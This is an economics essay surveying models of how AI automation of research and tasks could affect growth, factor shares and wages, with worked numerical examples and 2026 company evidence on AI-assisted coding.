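Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever makes this possible, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Effective research then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology.

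If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research inputs, the conventional condition for an explosion still applies. If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research can raise the growth rate but cannot make it rise indefinitely. So λ/β above 1 is necessary for a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but no longer sufficient.

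Economists have barely studied which case applies. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share code and records without years of training. Trammell therefore thinks the switch from human to machine research could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. The limit might then matter little in the first years and much more later, once there are too many virtual researchers for the available tools to coordinate. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so a million of them may contribute much less than a million different researchers would.

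Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. This would help separate the efficiency lost by working in parallel from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

Research may also need information that only the wider economy can supply, such as how a drug affects patients or how a process works in a factory. Trammell and Korinek point out that recent AI models improved partly because developers found ways to use the data on the internet, and that further progress may require data on what people learn on the job. If so, progress would depend on growth in real economic activity, however many virtual researchers were available.

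Faster innovation may also make innovation less profitable. A company that develops a better product earns extra profits until a rival overtakes it. If that takes one year instead of ten, many inventions no longer pay for themselves, and investment in research falls until new products arrive slowly enough to be profitable again. Aghion and colleagues show that if some steps in research still need people, AI could slow growth or even end it, because having products overtaken sooner discourages investment in those steps.

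This argument seems weaker for AI itself, at least so far. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, 2026, while its parent company planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure that year. A lab that replaces its own products can keep its customers, and it may value a better model partly because it helps build the next one. Companies with less to gain from their own inventions might behave differently.

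### What would change first

If AI is taking over research, research budgets should shift from salaries to computing. When λ = 1 and laboratories minimize their costs, the weight ξ in the research equation equals the share of research spending that goes to capital. Trammell and Korinek cite Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson (2024), who found that capital's share in AI research has grown substantially and that its growth is accelerating.

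Automation would produce this rise in capital's share of costs, but the rise does not prove that machines are replacing researchers. If chips and researchers are gross complements and chips become scarce, chip prices go up, laboratories still need them, and capital's share rises even though people do the same work as before. If computing's share rises while its price falls, substitution becomes a more likely explanation. But laboratories may also have discovered that larger experiments are worthwhile, so it would help to know which tasks researchers have stopped doing.

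A high capital share in research is also not enough for explosive growth. If ξ rose from 0.3 to 0.9 while capital kept earning a third of income in production, ξ/(1 − α) would rise from 0.45 to 1.35, still well below 3. In AI software, where ideas seem to get harder to find more slowly, the same increase could be enough.

Algorithms should also improve faster. For example, the computing power needed for a given capability might halve every six months instead of every year. But faster progress is evidence of feedback only if it exceeds what additional staff and chips would have achieved on their own. A laboratory that doubles both should speed up somewhat even if AI contributes nothing.

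GDP growth would probably change very little at the start. Suppose AI developers and their suppliers make up 1% of the economy, and their productivity growth doubles from 30% to 60% a year. That adds about 0.3 percentage points to GDP growth, which normal year-to-year variation could easily hide. Labour's share of income would also stay roughly constant while production still needed people. Investment in computers might rise sharply, but that would also happen if companies simply expected to sell more AI services.

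### What AI companies reported in 2026

Most of the companies' evidence concerns particular tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The company says AI is already speeding up AI development, but systems cannot yet design and build their own successors without people.

AI can increase code output eightfold while speeding up research by much less. If writing code takes up 30% of a research project and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole project goes only 1.36 times as fast, because the other 70% takes as long as before. That time might go on choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and working out what the results mean. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) provides outside evidence, reporting signs that AI had raised productivity in the code repository of Codex, OpenAI's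 programming tool. This evidence also concerns programming, not research as a whole.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components with people still involved.

AI's role in programming still grew quickly during 2026. According to The News International, AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. If the amount of AI-written code were a good measure of research speed, progress should have sped up noticeably over those months.

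On November 29, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. His remark and Google's earlier assessment could both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs ever more research effort just to maintain its pace, and AI could be supplying much of that effort without speeding up progress. The speed-up may also have begun after Google finished its assessment, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing faster releases more than faster research. An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, though both come from the company.

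People outside Google disagree too. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop, describes some observers who see AI's growing role in laboratories as a step towards fully automated research, and others who see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Counting lines of code will not settle the question. It would be more useful if companies published how fast their algorithms improve for a given number of researchers and amount of computing power, and whether that rate is rising.

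## Tracing the path while some tasks still need people

For years, perhaps decades, machines will probably do some tasks while people do the rest, and any early signs of a transition would have to appear in that period. Economists study this period with task models, which treat output as the result of many separate tasks and track the fraction that machines can do.

### From tasks to a production function

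Aghion and colleagues imagine all the tasks in the economy, from ploughing to auditing, spread along a line from 0 to 1, so that half of the line is half of all tasks. Output is

Y = (∫ X_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

where X_i is the amount of task i that gets done and the integral adds up all the tasks. As before, ρ = (ε − 1)/ε, but ε now measures how easily one task can replace another. It is below 1, so ρ is negative and tasks are gross complements. More auditing does little to make up for unploughed fields.

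Machines can do a fraction b of the tasks. In those, one unit of capital does one unit of the task, and in the others one worker does. If capital K is spread evenly over the automated tasks and labour L evenly over the rest, each automated task gets K/b units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1 − b) workers. Substituting these amounts gives

Y = [b · (K/b)^ρ + (1 − b) · (L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

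Collecting the powers of b turns this into an ordinary production function with two inputs:

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with A = b^((1−ρ)/ρ) and B = (1 − b)^((1−ρ)/ρ)

A and B are again capital-augmenting and labour-augmenting technology, but both now depend on b, the share of the work that machines can do. At ε = 0.5, the exponent (1 − ρ)/ρ is −2, so A = 1/b² and B = 1/(1 − b)². If b rises from 50% to 60%, A falls from 4 to about 2.8 and B rises from 4 to 6.25.

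In this model, automation has the same effect as making workers more productive and capital less productive, although one would expect it to make capital more effective. The same machines cover more tasks, so each task gets fewer of them, while the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. When tasks are gross complements, spreading capital more thinly matters more than using it more widely. If ε were above 1, both effects would reverse.

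The steady rise in B that growth economists usually take as given may therefore have been largely automation. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) supports this view with US data going back to 1950.

Automating one more task raises output only if K/b is larger than L/(1 − b), meaning that each automated task gets more capital than each remaining task gets labor. With two units of capital per worker and b at 50%, each automated task gets twice the input of each remaining one, and raising b to 60% increases output by 10%. With half a unit of capital per worker, the same change would reduce output, so firms would leave the new machines unused.

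Machines often become competitive gradually. Jones and Tonetti show that firms then switch a task to machines when machines can do it at the same cost as people, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises later, as machines keep improving faster than people. Even rapid adoption could therefore come before any visible rise in output.

In the model, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour equals the elasticity between tasks as long as b is constant. Once firms can respond to cheaper machines by automating more tasks, capital replaces labour more easily than estimates of that elasticity imply. This is another reason an elasticity below 1 in past data does not rule out a takeoff.

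### Why steady automation can look like ordinary growth

In the task model, capital's share of income divided by labour's share equals

(b/(1 − b))^(1−ρ) · (K/L)^ρ

Automation raises the first factor. Capital accumulation lowers the second because ρ is negative, so as automated goods become cheap, spending shifts to the things that still need workers. The capital share rises or falls depending on which effect is stronger.

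Aghion and colleagues found that the two effects eventually balance if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Then 1 − b shrinks at a constant rate, B grows at a constant rate, and A approaches 1. At ε = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year makes B grow by 2% a year. These conditions lead to a balanced growth path, so in this example output growth settles at 2% a year and factor shares become constant.

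The capital share in this example settles at the sum of the growth and depreciation rates divided by the saving rate. With 2% growth, 5% depreciation and 20% saving, that is 35%. Starting from no automation, machines do half of all tasks after about 70 years and 90% after about 230. People then do only the remaining tenth but still earn about two thirds of income, because those tasks are essential and expensive. Growth and the split of income between capital and labor would look much the same whether machines did 95% of tasks or 99%.

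The early path is therefore flat and can stay flat until very late, but this depends on the pace of automation. If machines took over 2% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1%, growth would rise at once from 2% to 3.3% and reach 3.5% after ten years. The capital share would rise from 35% to 39% over the same decade. These figures assume that machines already do nearly all tasks, so that A hardly changes. An economist would probably notice the faster growth before being sure that the shares had changed.

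Growth also has an upper limit, a point Aghion and colleagues credit to Pascual Restrepo. In this example, even if machines do everything, the capital stock cannot grow faster than 15% a year in the long run, which is 20% saving minus 5% depreciation. If B grows faster than that, which requires automating more than 7.5% of the remaining tasks each year, capital becomes the scarce input. Its share then tends to 100% and growth to 15%.

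Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year also means automating fewer tasks each year. Suppose instead that machines take over the same number of tasks every year and can do all of them after a century. At ε = 0.5, B then grows by 2% a year at the start, 2.2% after ten years, 4% after fifty and 10% after eighty. Output growth rises more slowly because the capital stock has to catch up. In the first decade, this economy would be practically indistinguishable from one on a balanced growth path.

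On the balanced path, the tasks that still need people are a tiny fraction of the total but account for 65% of income. If machines suddenly became able to do them, and the economy could move its capital at once, output would nearly triple and then grow by 15% a year. In practice, refitting machines and reorganizing firms would spread the change over years, but it could still be abrupt compared with the centuries of steady growth before it.

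Another weakness of the balanced path is that it assumes automation is the only kind of technical progress. Machines also get better at what they already do, as when tractors replaced ploughs and farmers later added satellite navigation. Growth stays balanced only if these improvements exactly offset the fall in A. Aghion and colleagues conclude that otherwise the capital share, the growth rate, or both will tend to rise over time.

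In one of their simulations, general technology improves by 2% a year and automation proceeds at exactly the pace that keeps the capital share constant for 150 years. Growth accelerates throughout. It equals the 2% plus the share of tasks automated times the growth rate of capital. If capital kept pace with output, growth would be 4% a year with half of tasks automated, 8% with three quarters and 20% with nine tenths. A stable labour share therefore does not by itself rule out a transition, though automation would keep to this exact pace only by coincidence.

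In another simulation, thirty years of automation alternate with thirty years without any. With suitable parameter values, this produces a period of slow growth and a high capital share, which is roughly what the United States has experienced recently. Other values produce a very different future from the same starting point, so a decade or two of rising capital share is little help in predicting what comes next.

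### How much output rises when a task becomes free

Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one is worth inverting.

The task model makes it possible to calculate the limit. Let s be the share of total cost that goes to a particular group of tasks (the letter does not stand for the saving rate here). With this production function, s is also those tasks' share of the sum inside the brackets. If they become free and unlimited in supply, their contribution to the sum falls to zero, because ρ is negative. The sum shrinks to 1 − s of its previous value, and output is multiplied by

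(1 − s)^(1/ρ)

At ε = 0.5, this is 1/(1 − s). Making a set of tasks free raises output by about 2% if their cost share is 2%, and doubles it if their share is 50%. The 2% case corresponds to software. Jones and Tonetti calculated, in a talk that Balsinde (2026) summarizes, that infinite productivity in today's software tasks would add only about 2% to GDP.

The result is very sensitive to ε, as the table shows.

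| ε | Cost share of 2% | Cost share of 50% | Cost share of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | × 1.01 | × 1.26 | × 2.2 |
| 0.5 | × 1.02 | × 2 | × 10 |
| 0.75 | × 1.06 | × 8 | × 1,000 |
| 0.9 | × 1.20 | × 512 | × 1 billion |

At an elasticity of 0.9, free software would add 20% to output, compared with 2% at 0.5. Using the 2% figure to argue that AI will change little therefore depends on an assumption about ε. The figure also covers only the tasks that software performs today. If cheap software allowed firms to automate accounting or logistics, those tasks' costs would have to be added to s.

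The formula also keeps the inputs to every other task fixed, but the programmers and computers no longer needed for software could move to other work. If they all moved and were equally good at it, output at ε = 0.5 would be multiplied by 1/(1 − s)² instead. Output would then rise 4% if software were automated and quadruple if half the economy were. Moving takes time, so the fixed-input figure is probably closer to the truth in the first year or two, and the larger one later.

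Weak-link models predict a gradual path with most of the gain arriving late, because each further group of automated tasks adds more to output than the one before. At ε = 0.5, making the first tenth of costs free raises output by 11%. If tasks that originally made up 80% of costs are already free, making another tenth of the original costs free doubles output. This is why Jones thinks growth will speed up substantially only once machines can do the vast majority of tasks.

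### Why the first tools in a job may save little time

In the models so far, automating one task does not affect how well people do the others. Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* drops this assumption. It starts from the fact that employers mostly hire people for jobs that combine many tasks, instead of paying for each task separately. One reason may be that doing one task makes a person better at related ones.

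Trammell's *The import of cross-task productivity* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. An AI system takes over the writing. If the programmer debugs the unfamiliar code as quickly as their own, the system saves half the day. If debugging takes 50% longer, it saves a quarter of the day, and if debugging takes twice as long, it saves nothing.

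A job with more tasks shows the pattern more clearly. Suppose a job has five tasks that take an hour each, and every task the worker gives up makes each remaining one take 30% longer. Using the first tool would leave four tasks of 1.3 hours each, or 5.2 hours, so the worker keeps doing all five. The time needed then falls as follows.

| Tasks that machines can do | Hours of human work |
|---|---|
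| 0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0 |

The first two tools together save 12 minutes, and the fifth alone saves 2.2 hours. After the first two, a researcher who counted the tasks that AI could do would report 40% automation, though productivity had hardly changed. Trammell suggests this is one reason language models can do so many small tasks without a large effect on productivity, and sees support for it in an experiment by Shen and Tamkin.

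The effect may extend across jobs. Machines that learn from experience could share what they learn in one job with machines in another, and could do a wider range of tasks than any single person. Automating two jobs would then raise output by more than twice as much as automating one.

Two other papers reach related conclusions. In Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb's model, workers concentrate their time on whatever tasks machines leave to them (the abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation*, 2026). Automating one task then changes the benefit of automating the rest, and a firm may have to adopt several machines together or none, even if the machines improve smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) also finds that gains from better AI are non-linear. It presents evidence that workers are more likely to hand a step to AI if AI also does the neighbouring steps, and less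 likely to use AI in jobs where the steps suited to it are scattered.

For a single job, these mechanisms predict a flat start followed by a sudden change. Whether the whole economy follows the same path depends on when each job changes. If tools could do all of an accountant's tasks in one year and all of a nurse's ten years later, the sudden changes would average out into a gradual rise. Earlier machines mostly spread this way, each in its own industry. A general AI model might not, because a single new version can improve at the tasks of many jobs at once. AI systems are also completing increasingly long software tasks without help, and if a system can take on a whole project, people no longer have to debug unfamiliar code.

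### How data can speed up most tasks and slow down the last ones

In the task model, b simply rises by assumption. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, explain its rise by the data that machines learn from. They assume that whenever anyone performs a task, the work leaves a record, and that machines' productivity in that task is proportional to

D^η

where D is all the data so far and η, between 0 and 1, measures how quickly extra data loses its value. At η = 0.2, doubling the data makes machines about 15% more productive. Firms give a task to machines once that is the cheaper option. People who do a job today therefore help to train their own replacements.

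If tasks are gross complements, machines eventually take over nearly everything. The economy keeps producing even the tasks with the least data, because it cannot do without them, and this production generates the missing data. But the last tasks take a very long time. With a fixed capital stock, the fraction of tasks left to people eventually falls in proportion to

t^(−η/(1−η))

where t is time. At η = 0.2 the exponent is −1/4, so halving the remaining fraction takes another 15 times as long as all the time that has already passed. At η = 0.5 it takes only as long again as the time that has already passed. On the balanced path of Aghion and colleagues, by contrast, every halving takes the same number of years. People keep these last tasks even though machines could do them, because the available computing power is worth more elsewhere.

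At first, the fraction of tasks that are automated rises at a roughly constant rate, as long as the existing data is large compared with what new production adds. In one numerical illustration, automation slows only once machines do about 95% of tasks. On a long enough time scale, most of the automation looks sudden. But the model's units of time do not correspond to years, so this early phase could last five years or fifty.

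Farboodi and colleagues get a very different result when they let people save and build more machines. More machines produce more data, which makes every machine more productive and leaves more output to invest. Output then becomes infinite in a finite time, and machines do every task by that date. This happens even if tasks are gross complements and additional data quickly loses its value. A fixed capital stock may fairly describe a few years in which chip factories cannot expand quickly, but it is a poor description of the long run, which is where the power law applies. The extremely slow finish therefore seems less likely than the formula suggests.

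Developers can also get data without waiting for ordinary production to generate it. They already hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to create training material, and build simulated offices in which AI systems practise. Farboodi and colleagues treat such spending as a way to start machines on tasks they cannot yet do at all. If developers aimed it at the tasks with the least data, the last tasks would be automated sooner than in the model. Individual firms have too little reason to do this, since much of the benefit goes to others.

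Some sectors may get far ahead of others. In one version of the model, a data-rich core, such as software, produces data that is very useful within the core but much less useful elsewhere. Early progress is then fast in a few sectors and flat in the rest. Stronger feedback inside the core can also delay automation outside it by making it more profitable to keep machines in the core, but the formula for when automation spreads implies that this happens only if tasks are gross substitutes. When tasks are gross complements, as at ε = 0.5, doubling the core's productivity halves the productivity that machines need before firms start using them elsewhere, because abundant, cheaper software raises the value of the tasks that complement it.

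Trammell's workflows and the slow automation of the last tasks could reinforce each other. If each job contains one task for which little data exists, such as handling rare emergencies, machines might do only four tasks out of five for years. In the example above, 2.2 of the original five hours of work would remain, and much of the potential gain in output would be unrealized. Studies of AI's abilities would then show nearly complete automation long before national statistics did.

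### Whether new tasks can keep people employed

All these models have a fixed list of tasks, but in reality new tasks appear, such as repairing computers, which was not a job in 1900. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models an economy in which researchers choose between automating old tasks and creating new ones in which people have an advantage. If both happen at the right relative pace, machines' share of tasks, the growth rate and the labour share all stay constant, however many old jobs disappear.

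Profit incentives push research towards this balance. Automation raises productivity by more than wages, so labour becomes cheap relative to what the economy produces. Inventing new tasks for people then becomes more profitable, and further automation less so. The model therefore predicts a flat labour share even while occupations change a great deal. Acemoglu and Restrepo caution that new tasks are not guaranteed to keep up with automation. Because the correction begins only after automation has made labour relatively cheap, a sudden burst of automation could lower the labour share for some time before new tasks raised it again. If capital remains cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, machines end up doing everything.

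In the past, new tasks nearly always went to people because existing machines had narrow uses, but a machine that could do essentially any paid work could do new tasks too, at some cost. Trammell and Korinek argue that ordinary growth eventually makes such machines worth building, and their argument applies to new tasks as much as to old ones. The exceptions would be tasks for which customers want a human, as they may in childcare or sport.

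Jones and Tonetti raise a different difficulty. When tasks are gross complements, adding an essential task can reduce output because it creates another weak link. They prefer to think of innovation as finding new ways to do old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. If most apparently new work is of this kind, counting new job titles overstates how much protection it offers people.

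People may still have a temporary advantage at new tasks. Farboodi and colleagues note that people can learn from far fewer examples than current AI systems, so people would do new tasks first and produce the data that machines need to take over. How long this advantage lasts depends on how quickly new tasks appear and how much machines can learn from similar ones. If new tasks appear quickly, even the most similar existing tasks are recent and have produced little data, so people keep their lead. If new tasks appear slowly, machines may be able to do each one almost as soon as it exists. Economists could look for a shift between these cases by measuring how long people continue to do most of the work in newly created occupations, and whether that time is getting shorter.

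## Predicting wages and labour's share of income along the way

The average wage equals labour's share of income multiplied by output per worker. Automation tends to lower labour's share and raise output per worker, so wages can rise or fall. If the share fell from 67% to 63% over ten years, wages would grow about 0.6 percentage points a year more slowly than output per worker, and would still rise as long as output per worker grew faster than about 0.6% a year. If the share fell to 40% in five years, output per worker would have to grow by about 11% a year to keep wages constant.

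In the United States, labour's share of income fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. Yet Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, conclude that falling labour shares have raised wages. They estimate that the fall in labour's share accounted for about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that more automation would raise average wages in the United States and eleven other rich countries. They also prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that maximizes wages depends only on capital per worker.

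The theorem is more secure than the estimates. The estimates depend on the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars could change even their sign. Autor and Kausik note that the argument assumes competition. If labour's share falls because firms gain market power, wages fall too.

### When workers stop being scarce

In the task model with an elasticity of 0.5, one unit of labour and a fixed capital stock of 4, the wage first rises and then falls as machines become able to do more of the tasks.

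| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour's share | Return on each unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 98% | 0.01 |
| 55% | 3.6 | 2.6 | 73% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% | 1.0 |

Between 20% and 55%, output more than doubles while labour's share falls by about a quarter, so the wage rises by 73%. Between 55% and 80%, output rises by only 39% and labour's share falls by almost three quarters, so the wage falls by 62%.

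Automation lets plentiful capital do tasks that once needed scarce workers, which raises output and makes the remaining work more valuable. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes each extra worker less valuable. As capital spreads over more tasks, the gain from automating another one shrinks and the crowding gets worse. In this example, crowding starts to outweigh the gain at 55%.

Workers lose their scarcity altogether at 80%. To see why, divide the marginal product of labour (the wage w) by the marginal product of capital (its return R):

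w/R = [(K/b) / (L/(1 − b))]^(1/ε)

A worker earns more than a unit of capital only while capital per automated task, K/b, exceeds labour per remaining task, L/(1 − b), where b is again the automated share of tasks. These two ratios are equal when b = K/(K + L). With K = 4 and L = 1, that is when 80% of tasks are automated and every task gets five units of input. Beyond that point, some workers return to tasks that machines can do, a worker and a unit of capital become interchangeable, and further automation changes neither output nor the wage.

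This result comes from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), which defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do every task people can. The elasticity affects how sharply wages fall on the way to the threshold, but not where the threshold lies. With ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, wages keep rising until machines do more than 80% of tasks. They then fall by about 85% before machines reach 91% of tasks.

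### The race between automation and investment

More capital postpones the fall in wages. If the capital stock grew from 4 to 8 while automation rose from 55% to 80%, the wage would rise slightly, from 2.6 to 2.8, instead of falling to 1.0. Labour's share of income would still drop to 33%.

Korinek and Suh simulate this race between automation and capital accumulation in four scenarios, all of which start with labour earning 66% of income.

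| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest very slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

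In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the wage falls by 64%, from about 1.4 at the start to 0.5 after the collapse. In the burst scenario, wages recover because capital accumulates until workers are scarce again.

Their formulas also show how fast automation can go before it hurts workers in the long run. If machines take over 5% of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by 10% a year. Wage growth peaks at 18% a year, when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. If they take over 15%, wages still grow by 6% a year, but output grows by 18%, so labour's share of income tends to zero. If they take over more than 18%, automation outpaces investment and wages collapse. Once machines can do everything, no amount of saving prevents the collapse, because an extra machine no longer makes workers scarcer.

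Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise in wages robust, because automation currently acts like labour-augmenting technology. That seems right once capital has had time to adjust, but perhaps not before. Korinek and Suh's model economy starts with 61% of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital per worker. With that much capital, wages peak when 58% of tasks are automated, so further automation without more capital would lower wages immediately. The slight rise in wages at the start of their baseline AGI scenario therefore comes from investment.

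Trammell and Korinek are less sure about the later fall, because no one can tell from present-day data how productive workers would be once machines could do everything. Two versions of the model can fit the same data and predict very different wages after full automation. For example, at an elasticity of 0.5, one alternative version makes the final wage four times as high. Multiplying Korinek and Suh's final wage by four would turn the 64% fall into a rise of about 43%.

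Both results also assume that existing capital can move to newly automated tasks, but some capital can't. Tractors, for example, can't run language models. In an extension of their model, Korinek and Suh assume that a group of tasks suddenly becomes automatable and that firms first have to build the computing capacity to automate them. Wages fall while computers gradually replace people in those tasks, then rise again once all the workers have moved to other tasks. Computing capacity earns very high returns at first, but these fall to the level of other capital as firms build more of it.

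### A limit set by the cost of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies where wages end up if AI can do all work, given enough computing power. The answer depends partly on which kinds of work must expand for the economy to keep growing. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand or its price rises without limit, while supplementary work, possibly including hospitality and the arts, need not. Restrepo shows that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

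In either case, a worker cannot earn more than the value of the computing power that could do the same work. Suppose it costs $30 to rent enough computing power to do an hour of a bookkeeper's most demanding work. A firm would replace a bookkeeper who asked for $40. If bookkeepers asked for $20, firms would compete to hire them and use the computers for something else. Wages stay above zero because computing power always has other valuable uses, but they no longer rise with output. People who keep doing supplementary work earn less than this limit, since firms would otherwise automate that work.

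As computing power grows, labour's share tends to zero, though this could take a long time. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second. Eight billion human brains have 8,000 times that capacity, even at 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, the low end of Restrepo's range. If computing capacity doubled every ten months, computers would take about 11 years to match human brains, and the upper limit on labour's share would not fall to 50% until then. At 10¹⁸ operations a second per brain, it would take about 19 years.

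Restrepo also argues that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. In principle, some of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive market has to pay them at least that much. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse because Restrepo's comparison is with an economy that has no computing power at all. In the task-model example, the wage is 1.0 both without any automation and after the collapse. Wages could therefore fall far below today's level without contradicting Restrepo, since today's level reflects the automation that has already happened. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, also doubt that workers would gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation.

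The path to the limit depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, although pay in a given occupation may dip while machines take over one of its tasks. If computing power is plentiful and better algorithms are the constraint, firms automate each task as soon as an algorithm can do it. Wages then jump up or down, and people whose last task has just become automatable take a sudden pay cut. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two, because tasks require such different amounts of computing power. They cite an estimate that, even if costs halved every year, employing people in tasks that computer vision can already do would make sense for decades.

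### Why wages could fall sooner

With constant returns to scale and only two inputs, capital and labour, more capital never lowers the average wage. Better robots can, because they may draw investment away from the equipment that people use. Trammell and Korinek call this labour-depleting technology. They imagine one sector where robots work alone and another where people work with equipment. When robots become more productive, investors move capital into the robot sector until equipment has become scarce enough to earn the same return. The wage is then proportional to

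B · A^(−α/(1−α))

where B is the productivity of workers, A is the productivity of robots, and α is equipment's share of income in the sector that employs people. If α is one third, the exponent on A is −1/2, so doubling robots' productivity lowers wages by 29%. Wages rise only if workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as robots' productivity.

The same thing happens in the earlier model in which firms start to build robots once robots are cheap enough. If the cost of robots then falls by 18% a year, wages fall by about 5% a year even as output growth passes 8%. If the cost stays constant, wages keep rising with total factor productivity.

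Scarce land matters less, unless machines are very close substitutes for workers. Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that if land earns 5% of income and only machines improve, wages fall only when the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is above 20. If land earns 20%, the threshold drops to 5. But scarce resources can also hold back investment while automation continues. When Korinek and Suh give a fixed resource 10% of income in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25.

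Scarce resources also affect what wages can buy. Korinek's NBER article *The Economics of Transformative AI* suggests that energy, food and housing may become more expensive relative to computers, robots and human labour. A wage that keeps pace with average prices could then buy less housing.

Some people could lose a lot while the average wage rises. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace earn the price of AI's output, while the pay of workers whom it only complements moves with total output. If AI doubles the combined human and AI supply of the work it can do, the complementary workers' pay doubles relative to that of the replaceable workers. Replaceable workers could avoid this by changing occupation, but many cannot acquire the skills that remain valuable.

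It is hard to predict who would lose first. According to Thompson and colleagues, wages have historically fallen when automation took over mainly the most expert tasks in a job. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka note in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) that a shortage of robots might temporarily favour manual workers over office workers. So far, AI has narrowed productivity differences between people in some fields, such as customer service and writing, and widened them in others.

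Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* includes a guess that the chance of this happening is 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. The forecast covers only wages, and people could still live well on dividends or government payments.

### Why wages could keep rising

If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for workers, abundant capital raises wages even if workers themselves become no more productive. With a constant elasticity of substitution ε above 1 and no improvement in labour-augmenting technology, wages grow 1/ε times as fast as output. A tenfold rise in output makes wages 3.2 times as high at an elasticity of 2, and 1.6 times as high at 5.

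Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same mix of skills as the existing population leave wages unchanged once investment has caught up with the larger workforce. Immigrants with different skills raise the total pay of existing workers, although workers in occupations most similar to the immigrants' may lose. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages fall only if AI replaces labour more easily than existing estimates imply.

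After wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, they grow at the same rate as general technology. If technology improved by 5% a year, wages would take about 21 years to return to their starting level. If AI also automated research, technology could improve much faster and wages could recover much sooner.

Demand for services provided by people could also support wages. Besides childcare and sport, Trammell and Korinek mention the arts and religious services, and the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026) suggests the "relational sector" as something that could stay scarce. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs, such as judge and priest, for people.

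Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. A patient might well prefer an AI therapist that is always available and better than any person, so enough computing power could make up for the missing human. Thompson and colleagues reply that this argument does not apply to athletes, because people watch sport for the human struggle. If no amount of computing power can replace a worker, Restrepo's limit on wages does not apply to that worker.

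I find the reply convincing for sport, but the size of such demand matters more than its existence. Suppose people end up working only in human services, and these receive a constant 10% of all spending. Labour's share would fall from about 67% to 10%, so output would have to grow to 6.7 times its original size before wages returned to their old level. At 15% growth a year, this would take nearly 14 years, after which wages would keep rising with output.

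### What to expect at the start

A rising return on capital is the most consistent early sign in these models. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation always raises the return until workers are no longer scarce. Investment then pushes it back down, so the rise may be temporary, and at first it may be limited to computing equipment.

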